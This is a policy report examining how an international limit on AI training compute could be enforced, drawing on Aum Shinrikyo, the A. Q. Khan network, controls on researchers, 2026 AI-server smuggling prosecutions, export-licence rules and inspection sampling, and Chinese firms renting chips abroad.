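By the end of April 1995, soon after the subway attack, Japan's parliament had passed a law to implement the convention and another that made it a crime to produce, possess or release sarin and similar substances. Later changes tightened the supervision of religious corporations, let police forces work beyond their own prefectures, and allowed the authorities to monitor groups that had committed mass murder.

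If the ban on production that Article VII requires had existed in November 1994, the soil samples would have given the police a strong reason to search the compound four months before the subway attack. But to find the plant, the police would still have needed evidence from neighbours, purchase records and forensic chemists, and someone to put it together. OPCW inspectors would not have found the plant either, because Aum would never have declared it.

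Suppliers to Aum's front companies might have noticed something suspicious. Thirty years later, the OPCW is still working on advisory guidelines for know-your-customer checks by chemical sellers. Experts agreed on a draft in Nairobi in February 2025, and another group reviewed it that December.

An AI company should be easier to deter than Aum, because its executives want to make money and stay out of prison, while Aum's leaders were preparing for the end of the world. But the company may be harder to catch. Sarin left fumes, residues and victims, and the Matsumoto attack gave the police a mass killing to investigate almost nine months before the Tokyo attack. With a secret training run, investigators might find no clue until the model is finished.

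Private use of chemical weapons did not end when the convention came into force. In September 2015, Islamic State fighters shelled the Syrian town of Marea with sulfur mustard. Syria had joined the convention by then but had reported no implementing law, and a law would have made little difference in a place the government did not control. OPCW investigators distinguished this attack from those by Syrian government forces, whom they have blamed in four other reports, but they did not publish their finding on Marea until February 2024, more than eight years later.

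### Security Council Resolution 1540

Japan passed its sarin law after an attack. In April 2004, partly in response to the exposure of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass such laws in advance. They must adopt and enforce effective laws that stop private persons from making, acquiring, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also secure the related materials and control their borders and exports. The resolution binds every UN member, including the four that remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

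A committee of the Council collects national reports and records each state's laws in a standard table. It cannot inspect anything or punish anyone, and the resolution largely lets each government decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective". The committee's reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022 found more laws each time, but also persistent gaps. Controls on biological materials lagged behind those on nuclear and chemical ones, and states had more often banned an activity than built the systems to secure materials or police exports. In 2025, 21 years after the resolution, the OPCW was still contributing to workshops where Cambodia and Panama worked on national action plans to implement it.

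A similar resolution could help enforce an AI limit in states that do not join it. Tuvalu's lack of a chemical weapons law does little harm, because the country has hardly any chemical industry. But a company can build a data centre wherever it can get chips and enough electricity, and a country without a law on AI might attract those who want to avoid the limit. The Security Council could oblige such countries to pass one, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoed the resolution.

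Enforcement would still depend on inspectors and police. Under the lowest proposed compute threshold, inspectors would have too many possible sites to visit each one often, so officials would have to rely much more on sellers' records, informants and ordinary police work, as Japan did with Aum.

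## Scientists who take restricted knowledge abroad

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose smuggling network helped prompt Resolution 1540, learned much of what he later sold in an ordinary job. In 1972 he joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco uses centrifuges, thin cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the rare form of uranium that fuels a chain reaction from the common one. The same machines can enrich uranium for bombs. Khan saw secret designs and translated some of them from German. When he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, he took copies and the names of suppliers.

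In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court later quashed the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons. By then he was running the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands had no way to get him or the designs back.

### The Khan network

Pakistan's enrichment programme depended on imported parts, so A. Q. Khan built a network of foreign suppliers. From the late 1980s he used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology, and over the next fifteen years he supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran received components for about 500 P1 centrifuges, the simpler of two Pakistani designs, according to the newspaper Dawn. Libya also got plans for a bomb. The full list of what he sold, and to whom, is still unknown, as Laufer (2005) warned in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear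 Chronology*.

Much of the manufacturing took place outside Pakistan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* reports that Libya's parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company whose parent's largest shareholder was the son of Malaysia's prime minister. The company denied wrongdoing. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer and old friend of Khan's, gave the Libyans technical help. Some suppliers did not know what their products were for, according to a report that Dawn summarised, but others did. The journalist Steve Coll interviewed several of the main suppliers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2006) concluded from his article that they were mostly prosperous Westerners who exploited gaps in export law to make money.

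Malaysia and Switzerland belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and neither had an evident reason to want Libya to have a bomb. The cases of their firms and engineers are therefore closer than Khan's to an involuntary breach, in which a government fails to stop its own firms or citizens from breaking a treaty it has joined, because Khan's government, Pakistan, had never joined.

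The network collapsed in 2003. International inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuges, and Iran explained in October that the equipment had come from Pakistan. That same month, the United States and its allies seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya on a ship called the *BBC China*. Libya gave up its programme in December and handed over its documents. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted without his government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Khan spent the following five years under house arrest.

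### What Pakistani officials knew

Pakistan had made no promise under the treaty, so strictly speaking Khan's sales were neither an "involuntary breach" nor "deliberate cheating" by Pakistan. Foreign governments still had to judge whether Khan was acting as a criminal or carrying out state policy.

Several facts suggest that Khan acted for himself. He was richer than any government salary could explain, and after Musharraf took power in 1999, Pakistani investigators compiled a file on his expensive houses and concluded that he was corrupt. Many of the parts never passed through Pakistan. The general in charge of nuclear planning told journalists that senior commanders had known nothing about the sales. Pakistan's own account of its inquiry, published by Fox News as *The A.Q. Khan Report by Pakistan ISI*, describes an "intensive, thorough and aggressive investigation" in which the authorities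 detained even a director general of security.

That inquiry began only after Iran and Libya had exposed the sales, and the institution under suspicion conducted it. Other evidence suggests that the state was involved. Khan dealt with foreign governments for more than a decade from a laboratory at the centre of Pakistan's most closely guarded programme. Pakistan obtained ballistic missile technology from North Korea in the same years that Khan supplied it with centrifuges, which looks like a trade. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. He had an obvious motive to share the blame, but also an obvious one to take it all in 2004, when a pardon was on offer.

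*End of AQ network* (2009) does not take at face value the official story of one errant man and his duped associates, but it concludes that Khan made most of his deals on his own account rather than as a front for the government. The government's role probably differed by customer, since North Korea had something the Pakistani army wanted, while Libya mainly had money.

Pakistan's governments had also given Khan unusual freedom, partly because he demanded it and partly because the work was sensitive. The secrecy that hid the bomb programme from foreigners would have hidden his private business from auditors too. Officials could have failed to check what he was doing without deciding to allow the sales, and such neglect would be hard to distinguish from permission even with good evidence.

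Outsiders do not have good evidence because Pakistan questioned Khan itself and refused to let American or international investigators do so. It was also protecting a national hero. Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) records that many Pakistanis revered him as the father of the bomb. The United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and had little reason to push for access to him. American intelligence had followed Khan for years and had partly penetrated the network by 2000, yet the United States was slow to act, which shows that a government can know about a smuggling ring without stopping it. The comparison with Pakistan is limited, however, because Pakistan employed Khan and the United States was watching from abroad.

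### Laws that follow citizens abroad

The Dutch could try to punish Khan for what he did in the Netherlands, but he was not their citizen. A state has more legal power over its own citizens, who remain subject to some of its laws wherever they live. The chemical weapons ban relies on this power by requiring members to prosecute citizens who make such weapons abroad.

In October 2022, new United States export rules required "U.S. persons" (citizens and permanent residents) to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory develop or make advanced chips. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, called this the first time that American export controls on China had extended to people as well as organisations.

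The rule covered Americans' work in the Chinese chip industry only above certain technical levels: logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation, flash memory with 128 layers, and DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres. Americans could still help Chinese factories make older chips. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022) corrected early news reports that every American in the industry would have to resign.

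Companies did not wait to find out exactly where the lines fell. Within about a week:

- the American equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun or were preparing to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory, China's most advanced maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*;
- Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, had told its American employees to stop research at once;
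- ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, had ordered its staff in the United States to stop serving all Chinese customers while it studied the rule.

TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reported that Yangtze Memory asked American citizens and green-card holders on its staff to leave. RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022) cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of more than 40 Americans in top posts at Chinese chip firms, and hundreds more worked in lower positions.

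The rule took effect impressively quickly, even though regulators had not yet prosecuted anybody. Employers feared the penalties and did most of the enforcing, and ASML at first did more than the rule required. But the rule stops applying to people who give up their American nationality. TechSpot mentions reports of Chinese Americans who left the industry and of others who had to give up their citizenship to stay in it. Nobody has published a count of either group, so we can't tell how much expertise China lost. The American government later let some of its citizens continue working for Chinese chip firms.

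China had good reason to help these people stay. In an article from the Chinese magazine Caixin, carried by Sixth Tone, one executive said the government should offer them more support. If both countries had joined an AI limit, the host state would also be obliged to stop the forbidden work, and the researcher could go only to a country outside the agreement. The home state would then again depend on threats against someone who might never come back.

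### Exports without a border crossing

A scientist can also pass on restricted knowledge without travelling. American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, explains that even an oral briefing or a demonstration counts. Permanent residents and fundamental research are exempt. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, warned technology employers that giving other foreigners ordinary access to company systems can require a licence.

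Nationality is only a rough indicator of who might leak restricted knowledge. Japan therefore also applies its controls to residents of any nationality who are under the strong influence of a foreign government, such as professors who also hold a post at a foreign university or researchers who receive large sums from a foreign talent programme.

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to restrict access to Fable 5, an AI model Anthropic had just released. Fable 5 was a version of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model with added safeguards, but reports soon claimed that users could override them. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the Commerce Department responded by giving Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5. Anthropic replied that it could not separate foreigners from Americans so quickly, and disabled its models for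 all users worldwide.

The order also applied to some of the people who build the models. On 26 June, a week after the first letter, the department exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, and certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A frontier laboratory evidently cannot treat its foreign researchers as outsiders for long, even when the law requires it. The episode also shows that a government can shut down a legal company's service within hours, at least when the company obeys. It is weaker evidence about controlling secrets, because using a model does not teach anyone how to train one.

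### China's controls on AI staff

American rules mostly restrict what people may share or do, but in 2026 China also restricted foreign travel by AI workers. The first known limits applied to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. In May, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that the limits now also covered staff at Alibaba and other private companies. People whose advanced AI work the authorities consider strategically important need official approval to travel abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

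China has long held the passports of academics and managers of state companies. Nusca (2026) wrote in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that the focus on AI and the reach into private firms were new, and that outsiders did not know whether seniority or role decided who was on the list. By late September the authorities had told some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel, even for short trips, according to a further Bloomberg story relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). All of this rests on anonymous sources, though the accounts agree.

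In July 2025 Manus, a start-up whose software carries out tasks such as coding and market research, closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. In December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Chinese officials summoned two of the founders to Beijing in March 2026, questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April the government prohibited the purchase. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) notes that Manus does not train its own models. It builds on Western ones, so Beijing was concerned about the team and its software.

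Two published regulations now give such interventions a firmer legal basis. The first, in force since 1 July 2026, governs investment abroad and extends existing export prohibitions to indirect transfers. Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) lists the methods covered: sending technical staff overseas, organising people to work there, giving guidance across the border and arranging training. A company that lends engineers to a foreign partner may need clearance even if no money changes hands. Officials can also review a Chinese start-up's transfer of its technology to a Singapore or Cayman company before any foreign buyer appears.

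Article 4 of the second regulation, in force since 15 September, lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar a citizen from leaving the country who has violated export or technology-transfer rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives no maximum length for this ban, although other bans in the same article last from six months to three years. The authorities must normally explain the decision in writing, but they can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

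A columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) took "may endanger" to mean that officials will act before any harm occurs. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at a Chinese firm, stress that the rule also requires a violation and that officials may not stop people merely because of their occupation or employer. If they are right, the travel approvals that Bloomberg described go further than the published rule, because the approvals depend on a person's work and require no violation. China's internet regulator said that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). By 6 November, Hamamoto had found no detailed rules for applying the ban and no known case of its use.

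In October 2025, China also announced a deemed-export rule, which covers technology given to a foreigner inside China. It then suspended the rule until 10 November 2026.

Both countries designed these measures to keep an advantage, not to limit AI. China's travel curbs are meant to encourage researchers to stay at home and train more powerful models. The measures do show how much a determined state can do to control named individuals. That capacity would be useful under an AI limit, but a government that can stop a scientist's children at the airport will struggle to persuade a rival that it could not stop the scientist.

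### Centrifuges and training methods

Khan's customers could not do much with knowledge alone. To enrich uranium, they needed special metals, precise machining and hundreds or thousands of identical centrifuges that ran without breaking. Libya bought designs and components from him for years, but when it gave up its programme in 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that the programme was still in "the very initial stages of development". The need for hardware slowed the buyers and let investigators look for evidence by searching a ship and swabbing machines.

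An AI method can be easy to take abroad. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, appeared in 2017 in a paper of about 15 pages. A researcher who has worked on a secret improvement may be able to reproduce the main idea from memory, which a border search cannot detect. If another laboratory later uses the same idea, it may have hired somebody who knew it or discovered it independently. Without a document or a witness, a rival could not establish that a leak had happened, let alone which government was responsible.

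Using the method on a large scale still takes chips. A researcher who moves to a country without them is in roughly Libya's position, except that a company can rent chips abroad far more easily than anyone can rent a centrifuge plant. Hardware controls would therefore limit much of the damage from a leak, but better methods gradually weaken those controls. Suppose a researcher leaves with a technique that cuts the computation needed for a given result to a tenth. The new employer could then use 10^24 FLOP to build a model that would once have needed 10^25. If the agreement bans only runs above 10^25 FLOP, it would allow this run even though the resulting model is one the ban was supposed to prevent.

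An agreement could respond by lowering the threshold as methods improve, or by restricting the research itself, which would require governments to police knowledge. The draft treaty examined later in this report includes research bans and interviews with researchers for this reason. Policing this knowledge would be harder than guarding centrifuge designs was in 1975, because far more people know how to train a large model and companies constantly hire them from one another. American deemed-export law exempts fundamental research, and a research ban could not keep an exemption that broad.

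### The cost to science and liberty

Controls on people can also damage the country that imposes them. In 2018 the American government began the China Initiative, a programme to investigate scientists suspected of passing technology to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2021 and dropped the charges a year later. Gordon reports that in 2021 more than 1,400 Chinese academics gave up their American affiliations, 22 per cent more than the year before. The pandemic and better jobs in China may account for some of those departures, so the figure does not measure the programme's effect. The government ended the initiative in February 2022, citing a perception that it unfairly singled out people of Chinese origin.

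China's curbs could have the same result. According to InternetUA's summary, Bloomberg's September report suggested that ambitious specialists might leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. Whether or not the curbs work, travel approvals limit the liberty of people who have broken no law, and a ban without written notice is difficult to challenge. Restrictions on spouses and children are even harder to defend, because these relatives don't hold any secrets.

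Defenders of controls reply that the controls can be much narrower. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends technology control plans, written procedures that set out who may see which controlled material and under what conditions. The plans combine staff screening and training with physical and computer security, and they let most foreign employees do their jobs while isolating the few cases that need a licence. They are a good alternative to excluding foreigners from laboratories, but they address the Khan problem less well. A plan can reduce what each employee learns, but researchers who leave still take that knowledge with them.

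For an AI limit, the American rule on chip workers is probably a better model than the Chinese travel curbs, because it forbids a specific kind of help and leaves people free to travel, publish and change jobs. Fewer researchers would leave if the limit were shared, since they would gain little by moving to a country with the same ban. Those most determined to do the forbidden work would still have a reason to move to countries that had not joined.

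## AI servers smuggled past the exporting state's own controls

A researcher who takes a training method abroad still needs chips to use it. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, requires a licence to send them there. The smuggling of servers, the computers that hold AI chips in data centres, shows how far BIS can enforce that rule when billions of dollars are at stake.

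### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they got a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in its own name. Super Micro shipped the servers through Taiwan to the buyer, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. False documents named the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

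That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. A worldwide licensing rule from the last days of the Biden administration was due to apply from 15 May, so the smugglers may have been hurrying to beat it.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes a Super Micro compliance team that put shipments on hold and started audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that the buyer would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it ordered.

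The group allegedly stocked a warehouse with non-working replicas for an audit in August 2025. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), although the real machines had already left for China. Some of the replicas were reused in December, when the Commerce Department was due to inspect. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and others relabelling the equipment the day before the inspection, and prosecutors allege that Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

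Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw pleaded not guilty, as Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported in April, and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but no court has ruled on what Liaw or Chang did.

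Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the accused deceived the company. The company had broken export rules on Iran before, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Fortune*. If the company's account is right, the government was relying on a compliance team that two of the accused could overrule or mislead from inside the firm.

### Taiwan charges nine people

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), though Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the number as eight. The accused included an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. Company staff are supposed to visit the customer for any order of more than eight such servers. Prosecutors called the Nvidia manager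 the "key figure" who had authorised the release of the chips.

The group allegedly tried to export 130 servers, of which 74 reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four of the accused. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

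The case looks small next to the American one, but it would matter under a strict AI limit. If each server held eight chips, the usual number, the 74 servers held 592. A B300 does roughly twice the work of an H100, so the chips would match more than a thousand H100s, enough to cross the lowest proposed threshold for a training ban in about a month.

### The other American prosecutions

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, including the Super Micro case. The largest of the others is in Houston, where investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reported that Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in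 October 2025. Prosecutors say they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of hardware. Two other businessmen in the Houston case face charges.

The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* that prosecutors in Tampa had charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. The buyer on paper was a property company that, prosecutors say, had never completed a property deal. In Los Angeles, a Chinese national pleaded guilty to conspiracy over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars", Clough (2026) reported in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*. Three more people are charged with seeking chips from a California company to send to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S.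 Citizens Charged*.

The American cases involve roughly $2.7 billion of hardware in total, more than 90% of it in the Super Micro case. At least three people and one company have pleaded guilty. Those pleas include one for Sun's part in the Super Micro scheme, but the accusations against most of the defendants are still unproven.

### How many chips reached China

Prosecutors more often report the dollar value of smuggled servers than the number of chips in them. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $500,000, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 8,300 servers, or about 40,000 to 67,000 chips. The $510 million in servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks would contain about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. These conversions are rough because the price depends on the model and the buyer.

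The best-known estimate of the whole trade comes from a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Their evidence was incomplete, much of it press reports of individual deals, so they had to judge how much had gone unreported. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in about three months.

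The later Super Micro charges suggest that the newspaper's figure was too low. One network allegedly moved half that amount in a few weeks of the same spring, and prosecutors are very unlikely to have found half of all the smuggling in the period. Even so, nobody knows the total to within a factor of ten, and the known cases cannot narrow the range much because they include only smugglers who got caught.

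### The agency that enforces the controls

BIS is small for its job. Its budget was about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth more than ten times the 2026 budget. The agency's staff of several hundred write rules, process licence applications and investigate violations for every controlled product, not only AI chips.

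Inspections abroad depend on an even smaller group. BIS has had about a dozen export control officers in foreign posts, and as recently as 2024 one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Most of the smuggling routes in the court cases run through that region. An officer with such a large territory can visit only a few buyers and has little time to check whether a buyer has a plausible business reason for a warehouse full of servers.

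The agency has responded partly by raising fines, while government training for exporters has slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also found the Commerce Department engaging less with industry. Higher fines may frighten careless companies into hiring more compliance staff, but they do less to deter people inside a company who already expect prison if caught. With less training and contact, honest firms also lose some of the help they need to spot a false customer.

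### A licence requirement for five more countries

Until November 2026, sellers bore much of the burden of spotting false customers. Since November 2023, any company with its headquarters or parent in China had needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, as BIS restated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian or Indonesian buyer with no visible Chinese owner generally did not need one, so a smuggler mainly had to convince the seller that such a buyer was the real customer.

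Under a rule in force since 19 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule also covers sales within those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), gives a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason for choosing the five countries and allows the government to add others. The rule also restricts remote use of chips that never cross a border.

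The change lets officials examine a sale before the chips leave, when it is still easy to refuse. In the Taiwanese case, it would have applied to the 50 servers that went through Indonesia, but not to the eight that went through Japan. Smugglers could also move to other countries, or set up an American buyer to use the exemption. The property company in the Tampa case shows that a domestic front is plausible. BIS will also need staff to read the extra applications, and a busy official with only the applicant's papers could approve the same false customer that deceived a seller.

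The rule also pressures foreign governments. Countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip purchases. The United States is demanding something like the due diligence that an AI limit might require, but from states that have signed no agreement, and it alone will decide whether they have done enough.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that the rule was the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By the end of the month, Huang was back in the job after leaving it, and Nvidia had announced a larger export-control programme. EconoTimes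 reports that Nvidia's new compliance officer will answer to the board as well as to Huang. Reporting directly to the board seems a sensible precaution after the alleged events at Super Micro, although Liaw sat on that company's board.

### How long the schemes ran before charges

The time between the first illegal shipment and the first charge roughly measures how quickly the authorities respond. Where prosecutors give only a scheme's start date, the table uses that date.

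| Case | First shipment or start of scheme | First charge or plea | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 months |
| Super Micro | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Tampa | October 2024 | November 2025 | 13 months |
| Houston | November 2024 | October 2025 | 11 months |
| Taiwan | mid-2025 at the earliest | August 2026 | about a year at most |

The Taiwanese start date is inferred from when Nvidia began shipping B300 chips. The Thai case is left out because the defendants are mainly accused of seeking chips, so there is no clear first shipment to count from.

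Charges come later than discovery, because investigators often watch a scheme to identify everyone in it. In the Houston case, Covering Katy, a Texas news site, reports that chips left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 and that Commerce Department agents stopped another shipment, of 32 chips, on 24 February 2025. Agents therefore evidently knew something about the scheme eight months before the first guilty plea. But the table leaves out every scheme that the authorities have not found. Some have been running for years, so the true average delay is longer than the table suggests.

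Even 11 months would be a long time under an AI limit. A developer with enough smuggled chips to exceed the lowest compute threshold in a one-month training run could finish ten such runs before the first court hearing.

### When the owner prepares the inspection

The alleged deception in the Super Micro case worked on auditors because the people with something to hide controlled the visit. They knew the date, chose what to put in the warehouse and helped decide who would do the audit. Under those conditions, counting 2,107 boxes could confirm only that the boxes were there. Foam factories in China benefited from the same weakness when local officers phoned to warn them of inspections.

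Testing a few machines would be much better than counting all of them. If a fraction *f* of the servers are replicas and an inspector switches on *n* servers picked at random, the chance of finding no replica is (1 − *f*)^*n*. In a warehouse where all the real servers had gone to China, one test would have been enough. If half the servers are replicas, ten tests will miss the fraud about once in a thousand visits. If one in twenty is a replica, about 60 tests give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

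Choosing servers at random matters as much as the test, because the formula no longer applies if the owner can steer the inspector towards working machines. The inspector also needs to match each machine's identity with the manufacturer's records, or an owner could show the same working servers at one site and later at another. Unannounced visits to several sites at once would make that harder. Electricity records offer a cheaper check, since a replica uses no power. Servers that stay in boxes for months should also arouse suspicion, because AI chips lose value quickly and a genuine buyer wants to use them.

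An international agreement could make these inspections easier to arrange. An American officer in Southeast Asia needs permission from a government that did not make the American rules. If that government had joined an agreement to limit AI, it could promise access at short notice and send its own police. Inspectors would still have to know where to go, and chips whose owners are unknown would need a different remedy.

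### Do the prosecutions show that the controls work?

In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, praised the investigators in the Super Micro case for "swift action." The praise has some merit. Investigators reached a co-founder of a large public company, charged the three men about three months after the December inspection and obtained a guilty plea within another seven months. Taiwan prosecuted people in its most valuable industry, and 56 of the 130 servers in its case never left. No law stops every crime, but a conspirator now has to consider that a partner may become a witness, and conspiring to violate the export controls alone carries up to 20 years in prison.

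The number of prosecutions rises both when enforcement improves and when smuggling grows, so we can't tell from it which has happened. The share of chips found missing when inspectors check randomly chosen buyers would be a better measure. If that share fell from year to year, the controls would be getting stronger, even if the number of prosecutions didn't change. It would also help to know how each case began, because cases that start with routine checks are better evidence that the controls work than cases that start with lucky tips.

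Black-market prices could provide another measure. When smuggling becomes harder or riskier, a banned chip should cost more in China relative to its legal price elsewhere. Policy changes make these prices harder to interpret, though. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, one of the chips in the Super Micro indictment, and began to consider them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A fall in the H200's price might now mean more smuggling or more legal supply.

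Stations outside China measured the result of CFC-11 enforcement directly, in the air. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for chips. Until somebody does, the record suggests that American enforcement can punish large smuggling schemes, but often after most of the goods have arrived. That may be enough for export controls, which are meant to slow a competitor and can do so even if some chips get through, but it would not be enough for a training ban that someone could break with a thousand chips.

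## Training AI on rented chips in another country

A company that wants a thousand advanced chips can rent them in a country where they are legal instead of smuggling them in. It can then send its training data to that country and bring the finished model home. Several Chinese AI developers have done this, and American export controls did not forbid it until November 2026.

### What Chinese companies rented

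In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the makers of the Qwen and Doubao models, were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The report, published in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, cited two people with direct knowledge of the practice. They said it had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek was an exception, training in China on Nvidia chips it had collected before the export bans.

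The Chinese companies typically leased computing power from non-Chinese owners. Buying the chips for their own foreign subsidiaries would have required an American licence (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a cloud company in Japan. At least 11 state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

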